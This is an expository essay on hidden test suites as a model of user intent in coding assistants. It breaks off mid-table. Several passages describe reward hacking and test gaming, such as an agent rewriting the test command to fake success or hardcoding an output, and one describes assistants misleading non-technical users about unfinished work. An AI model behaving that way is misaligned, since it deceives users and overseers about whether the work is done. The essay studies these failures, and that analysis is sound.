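# Hidden test suites as a model of what programmers want from coding assistants

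## Hidden tests and what it means to call them the goal

A coding assistant is a program that uses a large language model to write or change code in response to a request in ordinary language. The request rarely covers everything the user wants, so the assistant has to work out the rest, and two users who type the same request may want different programs. A user's intent is what they want from the code, including anything they haven't said or thought of yet.

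Researchers who build and measure coding assistants need to write down the user's intent in a form that a computer can check. They usually use a set of hidden tests, which the finished code should pass but the assistant cannot see while it works. The hidden-test model is the stronger claim that such a set of tests can represent the user's goal.

### Visible and hidden tests

A unit test runs one small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the result that the test's writer expects. In Python a test can be a single line beginning with `assert`, which stops the program with an error if the statement after it is false. These three lines test a function called `dedupe`, whose job is to remove repeated values from a list:

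```python
assert dedupe([3, 1, 3]) == [3, 1]
assert dedupe([1, 1, 2]) == [1, 2]
assert dedupe([]) == []
```

A test suite is a collection of tests run together. The three tests above are behavioural, meaning that they run the program and check what it does, not how it is written. A two-line function and a forty-line function get the same result if their outputs match.

A coding assistant can read or run visible tests while it works, but it cannot see the hidden tests that decide whether its code is acceptable. Programming contests have long used both kinds. The problem statement shows a few sample inputs and outputs, and the contest website then judges each entry on tests that the contestant cannot see. A contestant who could read every test might write code that works only for those inputs.

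### Removing duplicates from a list

Two users might ask a coding assistant to "remove the duplicates from this list", one wanting the remaining values in their original order and the other wanting them sorted. For the input `[3, 1, 3]`, the first user expects `[3, 1]` and the second expects `[1, 3]`, but for `[1, 1, 2]` both expect `[1, 2]`. A hidden suite made up only of inputs like `[1, 1, 2]` would pass both a program that keeps the original order and one that sorts, whichever user had asked.

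Neither user has thought about lists that contain other lists. The fastest way to find duplicates in Python relies on hashing, which turns each value into a number for quick lookup, but Python cannot hash a list. A recipe by Tim Peters in the *Python Cookbook* therefore tries hashing first, then sorting, and finally a slow comparison of each item with the items already kept. Peters wrote the recipe for programmers who do not care about the order of the output, and he points those who do to a different recipe.

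The users also have not considered whether the function may alter the original list or must leave it unchanged and return a new one. Hackbright Academy, a programming school, has to specify this in its *Remove Duplicates* exercise, where the function must keep the order and must not change the list it receives. But the example for the second rule uses `[1, 2, 3]`, which has no duplicates. A function that removed the duplicates from the original list and returned a copy would match that example and still break the rule.

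### How benchmarks grade with hidden tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare models. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems. For each problem, the model receives the first line of a function and a docstring, a short description of what the function should do, often with an example or two. The model then writes the rest of the function. A grader runs the function against unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average, and accepts it only if it passes every test.

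Earlier evaluations had mostly compared a model's code with a reference solution. Chen and colleagues objected that very different programs can do the same thing, so similarity to one solution is a poor sign of correctness. They also pointed out that human developers judge code by testing it. In test-driven development, programmers turn their requirements into tests before writing any code, and success means passing those tests. Chen and colleagues conceded that few organisations follow the method in full. Still, their point applies beyond grading, because if programmers themselves define success by tests, a test suite begins to look like a statement of what they want.

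A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so researchers usually report a figure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes all the tests. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them pass, the estimate for that problem is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* all fail. With *k* = 1, the formula reduces to *c*/*n*, the share of attempts that pass. The benchmark's score is the average over all problems. HumanEval remains in use, often in an enlarged version called HumanEval+, which adds about 764 tests to each problem. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), for example, reports pass@1 on HumanEval+.

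Two of the original problems resemble the remove-duplicates request, and OpenAI's tests for them show how much a short suite can leave untested. Problem 34, `unique`, asks for sorted output. Its only test is identical to the example in the docstring, so the hidden suite contains nothing beyond what is in the prompt. Problem 26, `remove_duplicates`, gives the request yet another meaning. It discards every value that occurs more than once, so that `[3, 1, 3]` becomes `[1]`, and the docstring says to keep the remaining values in their original order. But the correct output in all three of its tests is already in ascending order, so a program that wrongly sorted its output would still pass.

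HumanEval problems are small and self-contained, while *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from real maintenance work on 12 popular Python projects. These projects share their code on GitHub, a website where users post bug reports and feature requests, called issues. Programmers submit fixes as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project can merge into its code. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and dropped any task in which no test went from failing to passing or the software failed to install or run, which left 2,294 tasks.

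An agent, meaning a model that can take a series of steps such as reading files and running commands, starts from the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It has to produce a patch, a file listing the changes to make. Grading then goes as follows:

1. The grader restores the old version of the repository and adds the tests from the original pull request.
2. It applies the agent's patch.
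3. It runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. These check whether the patch resolves the issue.
4. It runs the tests that passed both before and after the human fix. These check whether the patch has broken something else.

The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes. The median task has one test that failed and then passed, and 51 of the other kind. So in a typical task, a single test is the only check on everything new that the issue asked for. That test came with one particular solution, and whoever wrote it may not be the person who posted the issue.

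In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI equated passing the tests with fulfilling the request, writing that if the previously failing tests now pass, "this means the edit solves the issue". It also introduced a subset of 500 tasks that software developers had screened for unfair tests and vague issues. The best score rose from 1.96% on the full benchmark in the 2023 paper to 80.9% on the screened subset by February 2026. OpenAI then stopped reporting results on the subset, explaining in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that models had seen some of the solutions in training and that an audit had found many tests that reject correct code.

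### The same result as a training reward

Test results can be used to train a model as well as measure it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. For code, the score can be one if every test in the suite passes and zero otherwise. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call this all-or-nothing reward a "standard recipe" for training software engineering agents. Its obvious drawback is that a patch failing one test in fifty scores no better than a patch that does nothing. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise objects that a single success or failure signal discards most of what happened during a long attempt. Xu and colleagues instead give partial credit, with more weight on groups of tests that few attempts pass. A survey of more than 50 papers, *Reward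 Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), describes the general problem as turning correctness, efficiency, security and readability into a single number.

### Where tests and intent come apart

A request is underspecified when it leaves out information needed to choose between solutions that differ in ways the user cares about. Whether a request is underspecified depends on the user as well as the wording. "Remove the duplicates from this list" omits a detail that matters to someone who wants sorted output, but the order doesn't matter to Peters's programmer, who would take the values in any order. A user can supply missing details by adding to the specification, a description of what the program should do, written in prose, code or formal language.

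A false accept is a wrong program that passes the tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found one in a HumanEval problem that asks for the values two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's code sorted the values and then converted them to a set, which in Python does not preserve order. The code passed all of HumanEval's tests for the problem but failed one that Liu and colleagues added, in which both lists were `[6, 8, 1]`.

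A false reject is a correct program that fails the tests. Suppose a user doesn't care about order, the assistant returns `[1, 3]` for `[3, 1, 3]`, and the hidden test expects `[3, 1]`. The user would be satisfied, but the grader records a failure. Chen and colleagues encountered this problem when they collected extra tasks for training, because some descriptions were vague enough to allow valid solutions that the tests would reject. They had a model attempt each task 100 times and discarded the task if no attempt passed. This removes the worst cases but doesn't distinguish ambiguous tasks from hard ones.

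Test overfitting means writing code that passes the tests it was developed against but fails on other cases of the same task. For HumanEval's `unique`, a function that ignores its input and always returns `[0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123]` passes the only test. Most overfitting is less blatant. An agent may revise its code until every visible test passes and still mishandle an input that none of them covers.

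Reward hacking means getting a high score from the grader without doing the task the grader was meant to measure. An agent that rewrote the test command to always report success would be a clear case. The fixed list for `unique` could also count if a model produced it for the sake of the score, so the two terms overlap. Developers who train on hidden tests now screen for such faults. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the Beam team required tests to agree with the stated requirements and accept equivalent correct solutions, and ruled out test commands that fake success or suppress failures. One of the automated judges had to list the requirements found in the prompt and starting code before it looked at the hidden tests. This procedure makes sense only if a task has requirements apart from its tests.

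### A grader, a reward and a theory of what the user wants

People who speak of hidden tests as a coding agent's goal may mean any of three things, and the claims differ in strength.

Hidden tests can be used to grade finished work. For this, they only need to be accurate enough to compare models, and some error is tolerable if it affects all models about equally, which is not always the case. When Liu and colleagues added tests to HumanEval, two openly available models that had scored no better than ChatGPT moved ahead of it.

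Hidden tests have to meet a higher standard as a training reward than in evaluation, because training pushes the model toward whatever passes. A test that accepts a shortcut may do little harm in a single evaluation, but many rounds of training on it can make the shortcut a habit.

Hidden tests can also serve as a model of what the user wants. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies assistance games, in which the user and assistant share a reward but only the user knows at the start what it depends on. The paper suggests that in a coding task, this hidden information could be "a set of test cases that the solution should pass". The tests are then the goal itself, and the assistant has to work out what they are.

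Most of the evidence about hidden tests comes from grading and training, where researchers have used them on a large scale, and it does not automatically show whether this theory is sound. Read literally, the theory rules out false accepts, since a program that passes the user's own tests is right by definition. Mistakes arise only when the suite somebody wrote differs from the one that would represent the user. A bad test in SWE-bench therefore shows that someone wrote the wrong test, and a defender of the theory can answer that a better one would have worked. This answer works for the user who wants the original order kept, because adding `[3, 1, 3]` with the expected output `[3, 1]` makes the suite reject the sorting program. It is harder to apply to lists that contain lists, because the user has not yet formed a wish for a test to record.

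## The case for hidden tests as the user's goal

The usual way to turn a language model into an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate the model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that people can be misled into rating an unhelpful answer highly, and that rating answers one at a time does little to teach the model to ask what the user meant. They propose training the model in an assistance game instead, "representing goals as sets of test cases" for coding tasks.

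On this view, asking a question or checking for bugs has value only because it makes passing the tests more likely. The proposal is attractive because good habits should follow from this one aim, without a separate reward for each.

### The assistance game

In formal terms, an assistance game consists of:

- *S*, the set of states the environment can be in
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ, the actions open to the user (H for human) and the assistant (R for robot)
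- Θ, the set of possible goals, each written θ
- *R*, a reward that both players receive at each step and that depends on the state, the two actions and θ
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less
- a probability distribution that supplies the starting state and θ, and another that determines how actions change the state

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The two players' policies differ in what they can depend on:

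$$a^H_t \sim \pi_H(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta) \qquad\qquad a^R_t \sim \pi_R(\,\cdot \mid h_t)$$

The user chooses an action in the light of the current state and θ. The assistant has only the history *h*, which contains the states and actions so far, so it must learn about the goal from what the user does. Together, the two policies should make the expected total reward as large as possible:

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T\right]$$

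Here *R*₁ is the reward from the first step, *R*₂ the reward from the second, and so on up to the last step, *T*.

Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch the coding version, but the missing details are easy to fill in. The all-or-nothing reward below follows SWE-bench's grading rule.

| Part of the game | In a coding task |
|---|---|
| State | The conversation so far and the current code |
| User's actions | Messages, including the first request, and ending the conversation |
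| Assistant's actions | Messages and code |
| θ | A test suite |
| Reward | 1 at the end if the code passes every test in θ, otherwise 0 |

The idea is older than language-model assistants. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, studied an assistant that watches someone click through computer folders, predicts which one they are looking for and offers a shortcut. They treated the user as part of the environment, with fixed habits that the assistant could learn.

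*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the user as a player who knows that the assistant is trying to learn. Both players receive the same reward, which gives the user a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, even though the rules reward neither directly. A user who illustrates the remove-duplicates request with `[3, 1, 3]` instead of `[1, 1, 2]` is teaching, because only `[3, 1, 3]` shows what should happen to the order.

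Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that if the user's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant becomes a one-player decision problem with hidden information. Developers can then apply ordinary reinforcement learning to it, but the problem remains hard. Fern and colleagues had proved that it is PSPACE-complete even in a fully predictable environment, which places it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. They added that the worst cases are unnatural, because the user's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late.

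### When asking a question pays

Suppose a user types "remove the duplicates from this list". The assistant gives probability 0.7 to a suite that expects `[3, 1]` for the input `[3, 1, 3]`, and 0.3 to a suite that expects `[1, 3]`. If it writes code at once, its best choice is to keep the original order, and the code passes with probability 0.7. If it asks first and the user answers correctly, the code is certain to pass. If the reward for passing is 1 and asking reduces it by *c*, asking yields 1 − *c*, so asking is better when *c* is below 0.3.

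More generally, if the most likely suite has probability *p*, a question that identifies the user's suite is worth asking when *c* is less than 1 − *p*. An assistant that is 95% sure should ask only if *c* is below 0.05. The game needs no separate penalty for questions because the discount factor γ already penalizes delay. A reward of 1 that arrives one exchange later is worth γ, so *c* equals 1 − γ.

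Users sometimes misread a question or answer carelessly. If the answer is right nine times in ten, an assistant that follows it passes with probability 0.9, and asking is worthwhile only when *c* is below 0.2. If the answer is right seven times in ten or less, it is no better than the assistant's first guess, so asking has no benefit.

Whether a question is worth asking depends on the tests as much as on the answer. If every input in the suite resembles `[1, 1, 2]`, asking about order can only hurt the assistant, since either program would pass. The game therefore encourages questions only about differences that some test can detect.

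An assistant can find such differences by writing several programs and comparing them. *CONTRA* (2026) describes ClarifyGPT, an earlier system that samples programs from a model, runs them on the same inputs and bases its questions on where their behaviour differs. On `[3, 1, 3]`, some programs would return `[3, 1]` and others `[1, 3]`. But the share of programs returning each result would reflect the model's tendencies and might not match the share of users who want that result.

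The assistant could also skip the question, deliver the program that keeps the original order, and wait for an objection. The extra exchange would then be necessary only 30% of the time, giving an expected value of 1 − 0.3*c*, which is better than asking first. This assumes that checking the output takes the user no time or effort and that the user notices when the order is wrong.

### Faults the user doesn't see

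Users cannot object to a fault they don't notice. Suppose the hidden suite also contains this test, which neither user has thought of:

```python
assert dedupe([[1], [2], [1]]) == [[1], [2]]
```

A program that relies on hashing stops with an error here, and asking about order doesn't prevent this. If the assistant thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the suite contains such a test, then even after asking about order, the hashing program has only a 0.8 probability of passing. A program that falls back on slower comparisons, as Peters's recipe does, passes either way. The fallback takes only a few more lines, so the assistant should add it without being asked.

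Laidlaw and colleagues make this argument for the case where some tests are hidden from the user as well as the assistant. The final reward depends on those tests, so the assistant gains by looking for bugs that the user would miss. This case departs slightly from the formal definition, in which the user knows all of θ, but the assistant's problem is still well defined because a user's policy need not depend on all of θ. No conversation can reveal the hidden tests, so the assistant has to rely on what it has learned about test suites in general. The evaluation in *PersonaChatBench* (2026) also keeps the private tests from both the assistant and the simulated user. It uses 100 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems.

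This also lets defenders of the hidden-test model account for wishes that the user has not yet formed. A suite can describe which programs the user would accept after seeing how they behave, even if the user has no list of tests in mind. Few people would accept a function that crashes on part of their data.

Hidden tests should also give the assistant no reason to make a failing program look successful. Suppose the assistant knows that its program crashes on lists of lists. If its reward were a user's rating, a confident message might earn more than an honest one. In the assistance game, a message affects the reward only through what the user does next. A confident message may lead the user to end the conversation, and the tests then run on the failing program, whereas an honest one may prompt the user to help fix it. But a false statement about something that no test checks doesn't lower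 the reward, so hidden tests don't discourage it.

*SWE-Journey* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between work that seems finished and work that is. The benchmark gives assistants long tasks in several stages, with language models playing four types of user. Whenever the simulated user accepts a stage as complete, a program runs the tests for that stage to check whether the assistant has misled the user. On average, the code passed over 75% of the tests for requested features when the user was a software architect, and under 25% when the user was a non-coder. An assistant that only had to satisfy the non-coders could therefore leave most of that work undone. The benchmark does not train assistants, so it shows that hidden tests can detect the gap, but not that rewarding assistants for passing them closes it.

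### A building assistant in Minecraft

The main evidence that anyone can train an assistant this way comes from Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues made the goal θ a complete house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the user could see the house. Both players gained a point for each correct change to the grid and lost a point for each wrong one. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies.

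Training may fail to produce helpful behaviour even when a game's rules favour it. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, produced an assistant that built almost nothing. Most of its changes early in training were wrong, so it mainly learned to leave the blocks alone. AssistanceZero, which Laidlaw and colleagues developed in response, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts the house and the user's next action, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan ahead with a search method adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go.

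Training also needed a simulated user, so the researchers recorded 18 building sessions by five people and built a model that combined imitation of those sessions with planning. Working alone, this simulated user took 245 actions on average. With the AssistanceZero assistant it took 179, about 65 fewer, and the assistant built 26% of the house. With an assistant that had learned by imitating a human expert, it took only about four fewer actions than it did alone.

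Real people then built the same house alone and with each of three assistants, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it broke other misplaced blocks itself.

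Laidlaw and colleagues propose the coding version only as future work. Their Minecraft result makes it more plausible by showing that an assistant can infer a complicated hidden goal from a person's behaviour and be useful. But the Minecraft assistant received a reward after every step, whereas the coding assistant would have to wait for a single result at the end. The Minecraft assistant also could not ask questions in words. And because the user could see the whole house, the experiment had nothing like the test on lists of lists.

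### ColBench and SWEET-RL

The nearest thing to a working coding version is ColBench, a benchmark that Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SWEET-RL*, built at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley. In its programming tasks, an assistant and a simulated user work out a Python function together:

1. The assistant receives the function's name and inputs, with a general description that omits many details, such as what to do in unusual cases.
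2. It can ask questions. A language model that sees the reference code answers briefly in ordinary language and writes no code.
3. The assistant submits its function after at most ten rounds.
4. A program runs ten hidden tests, and the assistant earns a reward of 1 if the function passes them all and 0 otherwise.

A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, wrote the functions, descriptions and tests. Zhou and colleagues kept only the tasks whose function passed its tests, leaving 10,000 for training and 1,000 for evaluation. They inspected the evaluation tasks by hand.

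A single reward at the end of a conversation does not show which question helped. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes the same difficulty in the abstract game, where an assistant that sees its reward but not θ cannot infer what reward another action would have produced. SWEET-RL, the training method that Zhou and colleagues propose, addresses this by giving the reference code to a second model, the critic, which learns to score each turn by comparing more and less successful conversations about the same task. The assistant, which never sees that code, then generates 16 possible replies at each turn, and training favours replies from the half that the critic scores higher.

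The table gives the share of evaluation tasks in which the function passed all ten tests.

| Model | No questions | With questions | After SWEET-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.9% | 22.4% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.8% | 35.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o | 16.2% | 40.4% | – |

Conversation more than doubled each model's success rate, and training raised the smallest model to the level of the untrained GPT-4o. Much of the improvement came from the critic's access to the reference code. Without that access, the same procedure raised Llama-3.1-8B to only 31.2%.

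These results support the claim that hidden tests can reward useful questions, but the conditions are favourable. Questions carry no penalty until the tenth round, so *c* is close to zero. The simulated user sees code that passes every test, so it can in principle answer any question the tests depend on. ColBench therefore does not show whether an assistant will look for bugs that its user would miss. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a real collaborator might have only a general idea of the product they want, but consider it reasonable to give the simulated user the reference code because this makes the simulation more reliable.

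Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, trained other models on the same tasks. Their method learns by comparing five attempts at each task, and it learns nothing from the test results when all five get the same reward. Early in training this happened in about a third of the groups. They therefore added a second reward for each turn, based on how much the user's reply changed what the assistant did next:

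$$r_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big[\log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, o_t, y_{<k}) - \log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, \varnothing, y_{<k})\Big]$$

Here *o* is the user's reply, the *y* terms are the *L* words or word fragments of the assistant's next message, and ∅ is a placeholder reading "No information found". The formula compares how likely that message is given the reply with how likely it is given the placeholder, so a question scores zero if its answer doesn't change that likelihood.

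With this addition, the success rate rose from 14.0% to 42.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 15.3% to 43.9% for Qwen3-4B, both small models. GPT-4.1 scored 40.3% without special training. The tests were still essential, as Qwen3-4B reached only 28.5% when the researchers removed the reward for passing them and kept only the reward for informative replies. UserRL, an earlier method without the reward for informative replies, brought the same model to 34.2%. Under UserRL, the model's conversations grew shorter from the start of training, and it often settled on an answer before it had enough information. As in Minecraft, a reward that favours good behaviour was not enough for the model to learn it.

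Kong and colleagues also proved a lower limit on how much an assistant has to learn from its user. If there are *M* equally likely goals and the assistant picks the wrong one with probability at most δ, the total information it gains must be at least

$$\log M - h(\delta) - \delta \log(M-1)$$

where *h*(δ) measures the uncertainty in an event of probability δ. With no room for error, the limit is log *M*. A yes-or-no answer provides at most log 2, so an assistant choosing among 16 equally likely goals needs at least four such answers. The same reasoning applies to 16 test suites that each require a different program.

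Other researchers have trained assistants to ask questions by hiding part of a complete description. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) does this with specifications, then evaluates the assistants with users. *Asking What Matters* (2026) applies the method to repository issues. Questions from the trained model raised the share of solved tasks from 22.4% to 36.8%, while an agent given the full issue solved 41.6%.

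### The practical case for tests

Test-driven development provides an argument for the hidden-test model that doesn't depend on game theory. A programmer who writes the tests first has to decide what `dedupe([3, 1, 3])` should return before writing any code. The test records that decision, and the programmer can rewrite the function as often as they like, provided it still passes. The suite is also more exact than the sentence that first described the function. The hidden-test model extends this idea to users who have written no tests, treating them as if they had a suite in mind but hadn't shared it.

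Tests are also cheap to run, because a computer can check thousands of attempts without taking up anyone's time, and models can now write many of the tests. Deng and colleagues generated each of their long tasks, including its tests and reference solution, for about $57. They cite an estimate that labeling alone costs about $100 for one short task when done by hand.

Machine-written tests are improving, but their quality is uneven. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a model to write tests for SWE-bench Verified issues. A useful test should fail on the old code and pass with the accepted fix, and the trained model wrote such tests for 62.2% of issues. A developer who has the accepted fix can automatically discard tests that don't meet this standard, but a user asking for new code has no fix to check them against. *grounding coding agents via dixit*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, says that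 for a large old application, turning a person's goal into something testable is often the biggest part of the problem.

A test suite stays fixed once written, so it gives the same code the same result every time. An assistant cannot change that result with a persuasive explanation, though it might sway a human rater with one. This makes tests convenient for training. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) used hidden suites as a pass-or-fail reward for fixing real bugs, and the success rate rose from about 11% to about 43% in 60 training steps.

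Behavioural tests ignore how the code is written, so the assistant is free to find its own solution. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that after a model was trained with hidden graders, the tests it wrote checked what the task required instead of how its code happened to work. This is consistent with the idea that hidden tests encourage an assistant to look for its own mistakes, although the examples come from tasks that the model had newly learned to solve.

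Agents can spend too long checking their work. *SWE-Master* (2026), whose training also rewards a patch only if it passes every test, describes agents that kept writing and revising tests without ever submitting their work. Of the attempts that hit their limit this way, 24.3% had already fixed the issue.

### Who supplies the user and the tests?

The assistant learns to ask, check and report honestly only if the game it trains on resembles its later work. A developer has to supply that game, including the simulated user and the distribution of test suites. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised this objection to the game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, noting that the game replaces the problem of specifying a reward with that of specifying how likely each possible reward is.

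The remove-duplicates example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that 95% of the suites in training require the original order, but real users are evenly split, and asking a question lowers the score by 0.1. In training, writing code at once scores 0.95 on average and asking scores 0.9, so an assistant that does what training rewards won't ask. Its code then satisfies only half its real users, although asking would have scored 0.9 with them too.

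A poor model of the user does similar damage. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a simulated user so cooperative that it revealed the next part of its hidden goal whenever the agent asked if it had anything else to add. The agent soon learned to repeat that question, which would annoy a real person. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns more generally that an assistant trained with a model playing the user may fail with real people.

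*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which the user cannot correct the assistant. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and the robot assumes that the person places each block as if working alone. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, in some cases no move by the person can stop it from building that shape. A robot that treats the person's moves as possible signals can avoid this mistake.

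Defenders of the hidden-test model can reply that these faults belong to particular games and that developers can fix them. The researchers who found the repeated question switched to a stricter simulated user for training. This reply is fair, but it weakens the claim that good habits follow from the single aim of passing the tests, because the developer must first get the simulated user and the tests right. The distribution of test suites is especially hard to get right, since most users never write a suite and developers have no record of the tests those users would have written.

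## The case for tests as evidence of the user's goal

A second position on hidden tests is that even if developers knew which tests each user would have written, those tests would only be evidence of the user's goal. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) applies this idea to verifiers, its name for anything that judges an agent's work. The team writes that every verifier developers can build is "only a proxy for human intent, never the intent itself".

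The team compares verifiers on three qualities. A verifier is scalable if it uses few enough resources to run throughout training, faithful if it reflects much of what the user wants, and robust if its judgments remain reliable on unusual inputs and when a model is learning to exploit it.

| Verifier | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | No | Fairly |
| Language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No |
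| Human expert | No | Yes | Yes |

The team says that unit tests "cover only a thin layer of intent". Many of its training tasks come from GitHub pull requests, where the real aim may depend on a private discussion or a project's habits. The written instruction includes only part of that aim, and the tests may check something else. Some tests covered behaviour unrelated to the instruction, and others required the output to contain a typo.

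To filter out such tasks, the team built an automated judge and compared it with human annotators. The best version had an F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, of 81 out of 100 for deciding whether tests matched the instruction and 91 for deciding whether the instruction was clear. But an instruction is an incomplete record of what someone wanted, so tests can match it perfectly and still leave out something the person wanted but didn't write down.

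The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This limits automatic checking even when the goal is perfectly clear. But the theorem doesn't show that goals differ from tests, and a computer can always run a finite test suite with a time limit.

Defenders of the hidden-test model could accept most of this and reply again that a better test suite would have worked. A stronger objection has to apply even to tests that did represent the user's goal.

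### What a finite suite leaves open

A test suite is finite, but a function such as `dedupe` accepts endlessly many lists. This program passes all three of the tests for keeping the original order:

```python
def dedupe(values):
    if values == [8, 5, 8]:
        return []
    return list(dict.fromkeys(values))
```

The last line keeps the first copy of each value, in order, so it is right for any list of numbers. The `if` statement makes the program wrong for one list. A test on `[8, 5, 8]` would expose the fault, but another program could go wrong on `[8, 5, 9, 8]` instead. Whatever the suite contains, infinitely many wrong programs pass it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) applies this to coding agents. An agent that stops work as soon as the visible tests pass could stop at any program that passes them, and far more programs pass them than are correct.

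In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra calculated how little a practical test suite can cover. A computer at Dijkstra's university had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

Dijkstra also asked why anyone needs every multiplication to be right, when the machine will perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime. People need this because they don't know in advance which ones they will use, and because they want to think about "the product" without considering particular numbers. Someone who asks for `dedupe` also has a general idea in mind, and a list of examples is only a sample of the cases it covers.

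Dijkstra's rule has exceptions. Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, points out that if a function has finitely many inputs, a programmer can test them all. Even when there are infinitely many, tests show whether the function is correct on the inputs they include. For example, a programmer could run a date function on every date within 10,000 years of today, which is only about 7 million dates.

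Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved more generally that a single passing suite shows a program is correct if the method used to choose the tests is both reliable and valid. A method is reliable if a program always passes either all of the suites it allows or none of them. It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one of those suites reveals it. It is hard to know when a method is reliable. They gave examples in which running every statement, or every path through the program, was not enough.

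These results depend on someone being able to supply the correct output for each input. Testing researchers call the source of correct outputs an oracle and the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem, which Barr and colleagues surveyed in 2015. In 1982, Elaine Weyuker pointed out that some programs have no practical oracle, because people write them to find answers they don't already have. In the hidden-test model, the oracle is the user, who can't say what should happen to lists of lists before forming a view on them.

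The finite-suite argument is correct but easy to overstate. Few assistants would write a special case for `[8, 5, 8]` unless they were trying to defeat the tests. If the only serious candidates are a program that keeps the order and one that sorts, a single test on `[3, 1, 3]` is enough to distinguish them. Whether a suite is sufficient therefore depends on which programs people are likely to want, and the assistant has to learn that from outside the suite.

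### Working back from tests to intent

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to combine such background knowledge with an imperfectly stated goal. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She writes a reward function, a rule that scores the robot's behavior, with maps of grass and dirt in mind. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered. If it treats the reward function as the definition of its goal, it may drive into the lava.

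Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the reward function as an observation about what Alice wants. Her maps contained no lava, so a reward that ignores lava and one that penalizes it would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot should therefore take both possibilities seriously. The calculation follows Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of evidence:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi}\right)}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

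Here *w* is a set of weights describing what Alice might really want, *w̃* is the set she wrote down, and *P*(*w*) is the probability of *w* before the robot sees *w̃*. The term *φ̃* summarizes the behaviour that *w̃* produces on Alice's maps, such as how often the robot crosses grass, so *w*ᵀ*φ̃* measures how good that behaviour would be if *w* were her true goal. A larger *β* means Alice is better at writing reward functions. *Z̃*(*w*) adds up the exponential term for all the reward functions she could have written. In simulations on a small grid, a robot that combined this calculation with cautious planning went around the lava.

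A test suite can play the same role as Alice's reward function. A user writes tests with certain inputs in mind, and may no more have thought of lists of lists than Alice had of lava. The corresponding rule is:

$$P(\text{intent} \mid \text{tests}) \propto P(\text{tests} \mid \text{intent}) \times P(\text{intent})$$

Suppose again that the assistant assigns probability 0.7 to the user wanting the original order and 0.3 to the user wanting sorted output. The user supplies only the test on `[1, 1, 2]`, which both programs pass. Suppose also that 40% of users who want the original order would write only this test, compared with 20% of those who want sorted output, because users who want sorting are more likely to include an unsorted list.

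| Intent | Probability before | Chance of writing only this test | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
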